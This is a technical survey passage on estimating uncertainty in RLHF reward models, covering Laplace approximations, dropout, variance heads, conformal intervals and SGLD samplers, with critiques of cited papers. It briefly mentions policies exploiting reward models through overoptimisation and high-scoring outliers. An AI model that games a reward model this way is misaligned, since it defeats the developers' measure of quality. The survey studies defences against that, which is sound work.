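The calculation is also fast. For an embedding of 2,048 numbers, H has 4.2 million entries, and a developer needs to invert it only once. According to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), each response then requires a single pass through the network plus a matrix-vector product of order d². The variance has no sampling noise, unlike the spread of five ensemble members. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) adds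 this kind of posterior to a trained reward model whose head has only about 512 weights, without changing how the model is trained. A Kalman filter can update such a Gaussian as new labels arrive.

*RewardUQ* follows earlier work in replacing every factor σ(1 − σ) with 1, so that new comparisons only add terms to H and the old terms never need recomputing. This shortcut can distort the result. In the one-weight example, it raises the curvature from 3.3 to 11 and shrinks the standard deviation from 0.55 to 0.30. Rescaling can correct a uniform error, but the true factor is about 0.05 for a pair predicted with 95% confidence and 0.25 for an even pair, so the shortcut gives one-sided comparisons too much weight relative to even ones.

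The prior in H also has to match the penalty used in training. Training code usually averages the loss over n comparisons, while H uses the sum, so a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² on the averaged loss corresponds to a prior precision of nλ. The formulas in *RewardUQ* use the same λ for the training penalty and for the prior precision in H. Taken literally, with about 62,000 comparisons, they make the prior in H about 62,000 times weaker than the one that produced θ̂.

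### When frozen features conceal uncertainty

A linear head treats the embedding as exact. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* lists this as a limitation of last-layer methods in general, along with the assumption that the posterior has a single Gaussian peak. The fixed embedding is a serious problem here, but the single-peak assumption is not, because L is convex.

As with an ensemble of heads, no setting of θ can express a distinction that the embedding leaves out, and the Laplace variance doesn't show that the distinction is missing. If two answers about a drug interaction differ only in the dose and get almost the same embedding, u is close to zero, and so are the margin and its variance. The method then predicts a tie with high confidence, even if a doctor would strongly prefer one answer. Similarly, if the network maps a question in an unfamiliar language close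 to ordinary English questions, the variance is small because the comparisons already cover that direction.

This is most likely when labellers care about a distinction that barely helped the network predict text. *RewardUQ* found that, starting from general-purpose networks, frozen-feature methods did worse than methods that fine-tuned more of the network. Starting from a network already trained as a reward model helps but doesn't remove the problem. The reward models used in that study had already been trained on about 26 million comparisons, and the head's posterior treats everything learned from them as certain.

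One way to check the head's error bars is to retrain the whole reward model with a different seed and measure how much the margins change. If they typically change by much more than √(uᵀH⁻¹u), much of the uncertainty is in the features and the error bars are too small.

### A Laplace approximation over LoRA weights

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, extended the approximation to the weights of a LoRA adapter, which can change the features. The method, Laplace-LoRA, works as follows:

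1. Train a reward model with LoRA in the ordinary way, which gives adapter weights θ̂.
2. Estimate the curvature of the summed loss at θ̂, add the prior precision λ and invert the result to get a covariance matrix Σ.
3. For a new response, compute the gradient g of the reward with respect to the adapter weights.
4. Return the ordinary reward with variance gᵀΣg.

The last step approximates the reward as a linear function of the weights near θ̂. The formula is the same as for the linear head, with the gradient g in place of the embedding z. Yang and colleagues note that this linear approximation usually works better than drawing weights from the Gaussian and running the network with them. This is probably because the Gaussian extends to weights where the parabola no longer resembles the real loss.

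Computing g takes a backward pass for every response, so the method is slower than a linear head. For an adapter with a million weights, the covariance matrix would have a trillion entries, so implementations approximate it, commonly by treating the layers as independent. The paper's final formula for Σ has a sign error in the prior term, which should add to the curvature.

To measure overoptimisation, Yang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences as the gold standard. They used it to label pairs of responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, then trained a 70-million-parameter reward model on those labels. They then drew 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and ran best-of-n, subtracting a multiple of either the standard deviation or the variance from each reward.

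Without the penalty, the gold reward of the selected responses began to fall once n was large. The Laplace penalty reduced this decline. The penalty grew with n, as expected if selection was reaching responses further from the training data. Penalties based on the variance did about as well as those based on the standard deviation. An ordinary ensemble clearly beat the single reward model, and adding Laplace estimates to each member improved it further.

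The results support using the variance as a penalty but provide little evidence about its accuracy. The study doesn't check whether larger variances go with larger errors, and it plots the results without tabulating them. Its conclusion also mentions gains in reinforcement learning, but the results section covers only best-of-n. The small reward model may also have made unusually large errors, which would make a penalty more helpful.

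The formula for the combined ensemble also leaves out disagreement between the members. It treats them as independent and divides the sum of their variances by the square of their number. Suppose five members each have a variance of 1 and give rewards of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The formula gives a standard deviation of 0.45, the same as if all five gave the same reward. Adding the variance between the members' rewards to their average variance gives a standard deviation of 1.73, which better describes their combined uncertainty.

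*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) trains a model to infer a distribution over the reward from a few example preferences in its input. Unlike a fixed Gaussian around trained weights, this distribution can change with the examples.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each training step, to discourage the network from relying on any one of them. Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on after training, scores the same response K times with different units switched off at random, and uses the standard deviation of the K rewards as the uncertainty estimate. It needs no extra training if the developer already uses dropout.

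The version in *RewardUQ* starts from a language model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the model to comparisons without a separate reward model. The implied reward is β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The masks apply just before the final layer, so the rest of the network runs only once.

The spread from last-layer dropout has a weak connection to the amount of data. For a linear head that drops each feature with probability p and scales up the rest to compensate, the variance of the reward is

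p/(1 − p) · Σ θⱼ²zⱼ²

This formula does not include the number of comparisons. In the one-weight example with p = 0.1, the dropout standard deviation is about 0.19 with seven wins out of ten. With 700 wins out of 1,000, it would rise to about 0.28 because the fitted weight is larger, while the Laplace standard deviation would fall from 0.55 to 0.07. These figures ignore the small effect of dropout on the fitted weight. A feature with a weight of zero adds no spread, even if no comparison has tested it.

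Dropout throughout a network depends on the data in more complicated ways than last-layer dropout and can perform better. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* cites evidence that last-layer dropout improves on a single prediction but gets only part of the benefit of full dropout or an ensemble.

### Training the network to output a variance

A variance head is a second output that predicts how widely the reward varies. It adds almost no compute to scoring a response. What it can learn depends on the labels and the loss.

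Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, train theirs, called URM, on ratings of single responses for attributes such as helpfulness and coherence. For each attribute the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and one version of the training loss for a rating R is

(R − μ)² / (2s²) + log s

The loss is lowest when μ is the average rating for responses of that kind and s is the standard deviation of those ratings. If half the ratings are 2 and half are 4, the best values are μ = 3 and s = 1. The standard error of the average is about 0.32 with ten such ratings and 0.01 with ten thousand, but s stays at 1 in both cases because it measures labeller noise. For a response unlike anything in the training data, the loss doesn't directly constrain s, which could be large or small.

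Lou and colleagues also tried drawing a random reward from the predicted distribution and penalising its squared distance from the rating. The average penalty is (R − μ)² + s², where R is the rating and μ and s are the predicted mean and standard deviation. This is always lowest at s = 0, so training with it doesn't produce a useful variance. This version ranked responses better on RewardBench than the likelihood version, scoring 92.9 against 91.7 from one starting network and 89.9 against 87.6 from another. A developer who chose between them on accuracy alone would therefore pick the one without a useful variance. Lou and colleagues used the likelihood version wherever they needed the uncertainty.

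The URM paper describes the model's predicted variance as aleatoric and estimates epistemic uncertainty from the largest gap between members of an ensemble of three URMs. Both measures were higher on arithmetic problems, which served as unfamiliar inputs, and predictions with low uncertainty were more accurate. A predicted variance can therefore be a useful warning sign in practice, but the ensemble is needed because the loss doesn't make that variance reflect a lack of data.

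### Variances learned from comparisons

Comparisons contain less information about variance than ratings do. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, examine a model in which each response's reward is Gaussian and the probability that A beats B is

Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by ten leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so no number of comparisons can fix the scale. The formula also contains only the sum of the two variances. As most responses appear in just one comparison, only the network's generalisation from other pairs can split that sum between them.

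Fang and colleagues prove that two extra labels per response are enough to determine the mean and variance of its quality. One label records whether the quality exceeds a low threshold, and the other whether it exceeds a high one. For example, if a response has an 84% chance of exceeding −1 and a 50% chance of exceeding 1, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation about 2. In their experiments, the extra labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. The variance they recover still mainly reflects disagreement about quality rather than uncertainty from limited data.

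*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses only comparisons. Its model, PURM, averages the Bradley–Terry probability over the Gaussian distribution of the margin. The logistic function has a fixed scale, so the exact rescaling in the previous formula no longer works, but a larger standard deviation can still offset a larger mean. For example, a margin of exactly 1 and a margin with mean 2 and standard deviation 2.8 both give a probability of about 0.73.

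Under this loss, extra variance lowers the predicted probability of the label when the mean margin is correct and raises it when the mean margin is wrong. Training should therefore reduce the variance on correctly ranked pairs and increase it on incorrectly ranked ones. However, the code printed in the paper averages −log σ over the sampled margins instead of taking the log of the average probability. Because −log σ is convex, any variance in the margins then increases the loss, so training pushes the variance towards zero on every pair.

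PURM measures uncertainty as the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of other responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, rather than as the predicted variance. Suppose the other rewards all have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A response with the same distribution has an overlap of 1. If its standard deviation were 10, the overlap would fall to 0.44, so a much wider distribution would count as less uncertain. A response with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 has an overlap of 0.32. High-scoring outliers, the responses most likely to exploit the reward model, therefore tend to look certain.

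The reported tests don't rule out these problems. Sun, Cheng and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in a growing share of training pairs, and the overlap was highest when about half the labels were wrong. It was also 48% to 110% higher on mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese text than on familiar chat. But random labels and unfamiliar text may both lead a network to give responses similar rewards, which alone would raise the overlap. In reinforcement learning, the penalty delayed the decline in measured quality from about step 1,500 to about step 3,000. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the penalty works by measuring what the reward model has failed to learn.

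### Intervals with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction uses held-out data to adjust the width of any model's rough intervals until they contain the target share of answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to UARM, a reward model trained on ratings of single responses.

UARM predicts a series of quantiles of the rating, each with its own version of the pinball loss. For the 90% quantile, predicting a point too low costs 0.9 and predicting a point too high costs 0.1. These costs balance where 90% of ratings fall below the prediction. The median serves as the reward. The quantiles divide the range of ratings into bins of equal estimated probability, and calibration then has three steps:

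1. For each held-out response, count how many adjacent bins an interval needs in order to contain the actual rating, always using the narrowest run of bins.
2. Sort these counts and take the one 90% of the way up. With 999 held-out responses, this is the 900th smallest.
3. Give each new response the narrowest interval made of that many bins, and use its width as the uncertainty.

If the new response and the held-out ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the interval contains the new rating with at least 90% probability. This holds even if the quantiles are inaccurate, which only makes the intervals wider.

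The coverage guarantee holds only on average over responses. The intervals might contain 94% of ratings for nine tenths of the inputs and only 54% for the rest, and still reach 90% overall. Pan and colleagues prove coverage for individual inputs only in the limit of unlimited calibration data, assuming that the learned quantiles approach the true ones. The interval is meant to contain the rating a labeller would give, so its width includes labeller noise and doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty alone.

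The researchers compared UARM with other estimators on three datasets. For each method, they ranked the test responses by the method's own uncertainty estimates and evaluated its predictions on the half with the lowest uncertainty. They used two metrics, mean squared error (MSE) and R², which is the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain.

| Method | HelpSteer, R² / MSE | UltraFeedback, R² / MSE | PKU-SafeRLHF, R² / MSE |
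|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty, random half | 0.357 / 0.611 | 0.563 / 1.481 | 0.850 / 0.173 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.369 / 0.437 | 0.607 / 0.949 | 0.863 / 0.073 |
| Ensemble | 0.395 / 0.433 | 0.632 / 0.473 | 0.881 / 0.110 |
| Conformal quantile regression | 0.409 / 0.432 | 0.623 / 0.406 | 0.881 / 0.147 |
| UARM | 0.543 / 0.387 | 0.794 / 0.383 | 0.985 / 0.013 |

UARM was best on every measure. The next-best R² values, from methods not in the table, were 0.527, 0.770 and 0.955, so UARM's margin over those methods was much smaller than over ensembles or dropout.

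This tests how well each method selects responses with predictable ratings, which is useful but narrower than a test of uncertainty. Each method makes its own predictions, so a more accurate network scores better even if its uncertainty estimates are no better. The methods also select different halves of the responses. On HelpSteer, TorchNaut had a higher R² than dropout (0.527 against 0.369) despite a larger squared error (0.499 against 0.437), which is possible only because the ratings in its half varied more. The comparison doesn't report how often the 90% intervals contained the rating, or give results for a Bayesian last layer, although the paper lists one as a baseline.

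### What happens to the guarantee when the policy changes

Once reinforcement learning has changed the language model (the policy), its responses are no longer exchangeable with the held-out ones. *C-GRPO* (2026) shows that coverage then falls by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. At a distance of 0.64, a 90% coverage guarantee drops to 26%.

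In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) measured such a loss on a model that predicts what a robot's camera will show next. They kept the model fixed and changed how often its inputs included large arm movements, for which its errors were bigger.

| Distance between distributions | Coverage of ordinary 90% intervals | Coverage after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 90.3% |
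| 0.25 | 81.6% | 90.6% |
| 0.46 | 69.0% | 91.8% |
| 0.64 | 55.0% | 90.9% |

The last column shows a known fix, which weights each calibration example by the ratio of its probability under the new distribution to its probability under the old one. Mittal and Gupta estimated these weights with a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones. Under the largest shift, however, the 500 weighted calibration examples carried only as much information as 73 equally weighted ones.

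Reweighting is harder for a language model because the ratio of a response's probabilities under the new and old policies is a product over tokens. If the new policy makes each token of a 200-token response just 5% more likely, the response becomes about 17,000 times more likely, and a handful of calibration examples can end up with nearly all the weight. A developer with access to both policies can still compute the ratio for any response, because language models generate sequences piece by piece. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that exact probabilities for whole sequences are usually out of reach for other models. Reweighting also can't provide evidence about kinds of response that the old policy never produced.

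Best-of-n selection breaks the coverage guarantee even when the policy stays the same. If the model overestimates 5% of responses so much that their true rewards fall below their intervals, a set of 16 independent responses has a 56% chance of including at least one of them. Best-of-n favours these overestimated responses, so 90% coverage across all responses doesn't imply 90% coverage of the selected ones.

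Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe shifts during policy training may make UARM's intervals unreliable, and they leave recalibration during training to future work. Until someone tests recalibration, a developer who uses conformal intervals in reinforcement learning needs fresh ratings of the current policy's responses, including the highest-scoring ones, to check how often the intervals still contain the ratings.

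## Sampling reward model weights with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics

A Laplace approximation describes the posterior with a single Gaussian. A sampler instead produces many weight settings, drawn from each region of weight space roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is the sampler closest to ordinary training. Each step follows the gradient from a minibatch (a small random batch of comparisons) and then adds Gaussian noise. The gradient moves the weights towards values that fit the data, and the noise keeps them moving. According to *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues, 2026), Welling and Teh introduced the method in 2011 to avoid computing the gradient over the whole dataset at every step.

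### The update rule

SGLD uses the same L(θ) as the Laplace approximation, minus the log-posterior for n comparisons and a Gaussian prior of precision λ. One step with step size h goes as follows:

1. Draw b comparisons at random.
2. Estimate the gradient of L as ĝ = −(n/b) · Σ ∇log σ(mᵢ(θ)) + λθ, where mᵢ is the winner's margin in comparison i and the sum runs over the batch only.
3. Draw a standard Gaussian number for each weight, collect them in ξ, and replace θ with θ − h·ĝ + √(2h)·ξ.

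The factor n/b scales each batch gradient to estimate the gradient over the full dataset. With 62,000 comparisons and batches of 64, it multiplies the batch gradient by about 969 and leaves the prior's gradient unscaled.

The noise must have variance 2h, where h is the step size. Suppose L is a parabola with curvature A, so that the posterior is a Gaussian with variance 1/A. If the samples have variance s², a small step multiplies their distance from the centre by 1 − hA, which reduces the variance by about 2hA·s². At the posterior variance, s² = 1/A, the reduction is about 2h, so adding noise of variance 2h keeps the variance there. This amount doesn't depend on A, so the same noise gives the right spread in steep and flat directions.

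When training code averages the loss over n comparisons, a learning rate of a corresponds to a step size of h = a/n, so the noise term becomes √(2a/n)·ξ. Brosse, Riquelme and colleagues (2020) write the update this way in *On Last-Layer Algorithms for Classification*. If a developer leaves the n out of the noise term, the samples spread too widely, by a factor of √10 with ten comparisons.

### Four steps on ten comparisons

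In the one-weight example, labellers preferred the response with a worked example in seven of ten comparisons, and the Laplace approximation gave the weight a standard deviation of 0.55. If a batch of two contains w wins for the worked example, the estimated gradient is

ĝ = 10σ(θ) − 5w + θ

The table shows four steps from θ = 0 with h = 0.05, so the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32.

| Step | Weight before | Wins in batch | Estimated gradient | Gradient move | Noise | Weight after |
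|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 2 | −5.00 | +0.25 | −0.13 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.43 | −0.02 | +0.35 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 2 | −3.44 | +0.17 | +0.16 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 1 | 2.64 | −0.13 | −0.28 | 0.37 |

The first batch gives a gradient of −5, while all ten comparisons would give −2. These errors average out because the batches are random. The weight soon gets close to the best value, 0.58, and then moves around it. A histogram of its values over a long run approximates the posterior.

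### From a chain to an error bar

One run of SGLD is called a chain, and turning it into an error bar takes a few more choices.

The early samples depend on the starting point, so developers usually discard them. Brosse, Riquelme and colleagues keep them because they start the chain from trained weights. The chain then doesn't have to find good weights, but it still starts from a single point, so the samples take time to spread out.

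Neighbouring samples are also highly correlated. In the example, the correlation between weights k steps apart is about 0.835^k, which falls to 0.03 after 20 steps. Saving only every 20th weight therefore loses little information and cuts storage by 95%. Brosse, Riquelme and colleagues save the weights once per pass through the data.

Running several chains from different starting points helps check convergence. If their averages differ by more than chance would explain, the chains are too short or are stuck in different regions of weight space. Agreement is weaker evidence when all the chains start from the same trained weights, because they may have stayed nearby, which is more likely when the posterior has separated modes.

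The developer then treats the saved weight settings as ensemble members, averaging their preference probabilities and using the standard deviation of their margins as the error bar. With 100 nearly independent samples, the sampling error of that standard deviation is about 7%, compared with 34% for five ensemble members.

### What constant steps do to the spread

The update is exact only in the limit of small steps and long runs. A step of finite length overshoots slightly, because the gradient changes along the way, and the batch adds noise that the formula doesn't account for. If the Laplace parabola replaces the exact loss in the example, the long-run variance of the samples is

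(2 + hV) / (A · (2 − hA))

where V is the variance of the batch gradient. Here A is 3.3, and V is 10.5 for batches of two drawn with replacement.

| Step size h | Standard deviation, all ten comparisons per step | Standard deviation, batches of two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 0.001 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

SGLD thus agrees with the Gaussian approximation at small steps and overstates the spread at larger ones, but its centre is not affected. On the exact loss, the spread would approach the true value, 0.56. *The True Cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2017) derives the same pattern for another Gaussian model, in which the average of the samples is right in the long run for any batch size but their variance is not.

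Shrinking the step helps because it reduces batch noise faster than injected noise. *(Non-) asymptotic properties of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2015) points out that batch noise enters each update in proportion to h, and injected noise in proportion to √h. A step 100 times smaller therefore cuts batch noise by a factor of 100 and injected noise by a factor of only 10. *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (2026) notes that a standard proof bounds the batch noise's contribution to the final error by a multiple of √h. This bound is loose for the one-weight example, where the excess spread is proportional to h once h is small.

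A developer can also shrink the step size during the run. *Consistency and fluctuations for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (2014) proves that the samples then converge to the posterior. The step sizes must add up to infinity, so that the chain can travel any distance, and their squares must have a finite sum, which limits the accumulated error. Mensch and colleagues use step sizes proportional to (1 + t)^−0.55, which meet both conditions. Convergence is slow because the error falls at best in proportion to the inverse cube root of the number of steps, so halving it takes at least eight times as many steps.

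### More data can make the problem worse

In practice, most users keep the step size constant and proportional to 1/n. *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Brosse, Moulines and Durmus, 2018) shows that for large datasets, the samples then settle into nearly the same distribution as those from ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses the same update without the injected noise. That distribution stays a fixed distance from the posterior however large n becomes.

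Suppose the one-weight example now has 1,000 comparisons, 700 of them wins, with batches still of two and h reduced from 0.05 to 0.0005. The posterior standard deviation is 0.07, but SGLD gives about 0.37, and would still give 0.36 without the injected noise. Nearly all of the spread therefore comes from the random choice of batches, because the variance of the batch gradient grows with n² while the curvature grows only with n.

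With a fixed batch size, the step has to shrink in proportion to 1/n² to avoid this. Brosse, Moulines and Durmus also analyse a correction called a control variate. It subtracts from each comparison's gradient the gradient of the same comparison at the best weights, θ̂:

ĝ = λ(θ − θ̂) + (n/b) · Σ [∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇Lᵢ(θ̂)]

where Lᵢ is the loss on comparison i. Near θ̂ the two gradients almost cancel, and so does most of the noise. In the one-weight example the correction removes all of it, since every comparison has the same features, and the spread returns to 0.07. The guarantee requires a posterior with a single peak and a good estimate of where that peak is. For a LoRA adapter, the correction needs a second gradient computation per batch and loses its value as the chain moves away from θ̂.

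Small steps may also cancel out the computation saved by using minibatches. *On the computational cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Majka, Nagapetyan and colleagues, 2026) compares the total computation needed to reach a given error ε with minibatches and with full gradients. Up to constant factors, full gradients need less computation only when n is below 1/ε and the batch is also small. The paper also corrects an earlier analysis that found no effect of batch size on total computation.

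For 62,000 comparisons, batches of 64 and an error of 0.0004, which is about a tenth of 1/√n, the natural scale for the posterior's width, their formulas imply that the minibatch sampler needs about 25 times less computation. Their theory again assumes a single-peaked posterior and omits constant factors that could change this estimate.

### Weights that no comparison tests

Short runs cause the opposite error. For example, if a linear head is trained on 62,000 comparisons, none of them in Welsh, the posterior for the weight on the Welsh feature is the same as the prior, which might have a standard deviation of 1.

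If the other comparisons resemble those in the one-weight example, keeping the batch noise below a tenth of the injected variance requires a step of at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. A weight that affects every comparison then takes about 4,800 steps, or five passes through the data, to reach a value nearly independent of its starting value. Only the prior constrains the Welsh weight, so it takes about 63 million steps, or 65,000 passes. A chain of 50,000 steps starting from the trained weights would give the Welsh weight a standard deviation of 0.04 instead of 1.

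The reward model's estimated uncertainty would then be close to zero for Welsh answers, unlike with the Laplace approximation, and slightly inflated by batch noise for familiar ones. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.1 would cut the wait to about 630,000 steps, which is still long. Comparing chains that each start from a random draw from the prior would expose the problem, but comparing chains that all start from the trained weights would not, since the Welsh weight would have barely moved in any of them.

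Rounding error also matters at steps this small. The noise in each step has a standard deviation of 0.00018, and bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, stores values near 0.02 in increments of 0.00012. Zhang, Wilson and De Sa (2022), in *Low-Precision Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, show that rounding the stored weights at every step can push the samples arbitrarily far from the posterior as the step size h shrinks, because rounding adds variance that doesn't shrink with h. They fix this with a rounding rule that accounts for the variance it adds, or by keeping a full-precision copy of the weights, which takes little memory for a head or an adapter. With these fixes, 8-bit arithmetic did about as well as full precision on image and text classification.

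### Preconditioning and momentum

Preconditioning gives different weights different step sizes. It multiplies the gradient by a matrix P and scales the noise to match:

θ ← θ − hP·ĝ + √(2h)·P^(1/2)·ξ

If P is the inverse of the curvature, the Welsh weight takes steps about 13,000 times larger than a well-tested weight, and both cover their range in a similar number of steps. In the parabola, P multiplies both the variance that the pull removes and the variance that the noise adds, so it cancels and the posterior stays the same.

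Scaling the gradient without scaling the noise changes the distribution that the chain samples. If a developer multiplies only the gradient by four, the samples have a quarter of the posterior variance, and the standard deviation in the ten-comparison example falls from 0.55 to 0.28. Optimisers such as Adam can cause this problem because they divide each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. This enlarges small gradients, so if the noise is not scaled to match, the weights with small gradients vary too little across samples. Weights with few relevant comparisons often have small gradients, so they are often affected.

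A second complication is that when P depends on the current weights, exact sampling needs an extra term in the update, made of the derivatives of P. Without it, the chain stays too long in regions where P is small and its steps are short. With one weight, it samples from a density proportional to the posterior divided by P.

*Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (Sahin, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, with a theoretical algorithm that shortens the step where the gradient is large. Its guarantee covers an average that weights each sample by its step length. A user who saved one sample per step and weighted them all equally would be sampling from a different distribution.

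Momentum variants, such as stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, give each weight a velocity v:

v ← (1 − α)·v − h·ĝ + √(2αh)·ξ, then θ ← θ + v

The friction α sets how quickly the velocity decays, and the injected noise has to match it. Plain SGLD moves at random along flat directions, while a velocity keeps the weight moving the same way for about 1/α steps. For a Gaussian posterior with exact gradients and good tuning, the number of steps needed grows with the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest curvatures, rather than with the ratio itself. For a ratio of 13,000, the square root is about 114. Batch noise reduces this gain because it adds noise that the friction doesn't balance.

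### Clipping

Training code usually clips gradients, which means shortening any that exceed a set size. Clipping does little harm when the aim is to find good weights, but it changes the distribution a sampler draws from. If the one-weight sampler clips the gradient at 1 and adds the usual noise, the gradient pulls distant weights back towards the centre much too weakly, and the standard deviation of the samples rises from 0.55 to about 1.4.

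Clipping the whole update, including the noise, has the opposite effect. Mensch and colleagues prove that clipping each coordinate of the update at √(2h) reduces the variance of the noise to 52% of its proper value, however small the steps are. The average drift also falls, to 68% of its proper value. In the example, the resulting standard deviation is 0.48, which makes the model look more certain than it is.

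The safer version applies the same limit only to the gradient, before adding the full noise. The largest gradient it allows is √(2/h), where h is the step size, which gives 6.3 at h = 0.05 and 45 at h = 0.001. The limit loosens as h shrinks, so the bias disappears as h approaches zero.

### Moving on a lattice

Mensch and colleagues propose a different remedy, the stochastic gradient lattice random walk (SGLRW). Each weight moves up or down by exactly √(2h) at every step, and the gradient only affects the odds:

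probability of moving up = ½ − ½ · √(h/2) · ĝ

At the first step of the example, the gradient of −5 gives a 90% chance of moving up by 0.32. The average move is 0.25, the same as in SGLD. A very inaccurate gradient can at worst make the direction certain, whereas in SGLD it could move the weight far across the posterior.

Batch noise also can't inflate the variance of a single weight's step, because the step size is fixed. In the parabola version of the example, the spread is exactly 0.55 at any step size that keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1. At h = 0.05, a batch of two losses near the best weight breaks that condition, because its gradient is 7.0 and the limit is 6.3. The implementation then truncates the probability, which brings back some bias. Batch noise still distorts the correlations between weights.

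Mensch and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the samples and the true posterior in a linear regression with 20 weights and 1,000 data points, where the posterior is known. With batches of 16, the divergence was 0.175 for SGLD, 0.204 for clipped SGLD and 0.070 for the lattice sampler, close to the 0.055 that sampling error alone would produce. With a step ten times larger, the figures were 7.2, 8.5 and 2.3, so all three samplers did badly, though the lattice sampler was still the most accurate.

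A second test, a logistic regression on medical data, is closer to a Bradley–Terry head and less favourable to the lattice sampler. The lattice sampler clearly outperformed plain SGLD at the largest and smallest of three step sizes, and SGLD failed completely with the largest step and very small batches. At the middle step, however, SGLD was more accurate for batches of eight or more. For batches of 16 or more, SGLD at its best step size outperformed the lattice sampler at its own best step size, so the lattice sampler mainly helps users who can't tune the step size.

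### Heavy-tailed gradients in a language model

Sahin and colleagues asked whether the batch gradients of a language model contain the rare, very large errors that break SGLD. They fine-tuned rank-8 LoRA adapters on Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, using OpenBookQA, a set of four-choice science questions. At five points in a run of 5,000 steps, they compared the gradient from each of 1,239 batches of four questions with the gradient over all 4,957 training questions.

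The histogram of the errors had a long right tail and resembled draws from a fitted distribution with infinite variance. Errors drawn from a finite set of questions can't have infinite variance, so the resemblance only describes the tail's shape over the observed range. At the first three of the five points, the fitted tail parameter was at the edge of the range the researchers allowed. Taken literally, these fits imply that the errors have no finite mean, but the researchers' theorems require one.

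They also found larger errors at weights further from the final weights. Those weights came from earlier in training, so we can't tell whether the larger errors are related to distance or to training time.

Their remedy estimates the gradient in four steps:

1. Compute the gradient on each of four training examples.
2. Take the geometric median of the first three, the point with the smallest total distance to them.
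3. Subtract this median from the fourth gradient, and shorten the difference if it exceeds a limit.
4. Add the median back.

A single extreme gradient among the first three hardly moves the median, and the limit reduces the effect of an extreme fourth. Because the limit applies to the difference rather than to the gradient itself, it preserves gradients that are large for reasons other than noise. In two-dimensional tests with infinite-variance noise, the robust sampler closely followed one with exact gradients, while plain SGLD diverged. The theorems guarantee convergence in relative Fisher information, which compares the slopes of two log-densities. This measure can be small even when a chain draws the wrong share of samples from separated modes.

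For language models, Sahin and colleagues passed the robust gradient to AdamW, a variant of Adam, and added Gaussian noise after each update, a combination the theorems don't cover. For each random seed, they ran this method ten times, kept the final adapter from each run and averaged the ten sets of answer probabilities. The table gives results on the 500 test questions, averaged over four seeds.

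| Method | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapter | 91.4% | 0.617 | 0.070 |
| Single adapter with temperature scaling | 91.4% | 0.293 | 0.031 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 91.6% | 0.459 | 0.058 |
| Laplace approximation | 91.9% | 0.317 | 0.093 |
| Plain Langevin sampling | 86.7% | 0.370 | 0.045 |
| Robust version with AdamW | 92.1% | 0.264 | 0.030 |

The robust version had the highest accuracy and the lowest negative log-likelihood of the eleven methods studied. Plain Langevin sampling was about five percentage points less accurate than a single adapter, which is a lot to give up for better calibration. The other gaps in accuracy are small, as 0.4 points is two questions out of 500.

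Temperature scaling, which divides a trained model's outputs by one fitted number, had about the same ECE as the robust version but needed one training run instead of ten. On a second task, yes-or-no questions about medical images, its ECE was lower (0.036 versus 0.051). But temperature scaling can't distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and these tests don't measure whether the robust version can.

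The experiment also doesn't show that the robust gradient caused the improvement. The plain sampler used a fixed step size and ordinary gradients, so the two methods differ in both respects. A run with AdamW, noise and ordinary gradients would separate the effects of these differences. The researchers used that combination to measure the gradient errors but didn't include it in the comparison.

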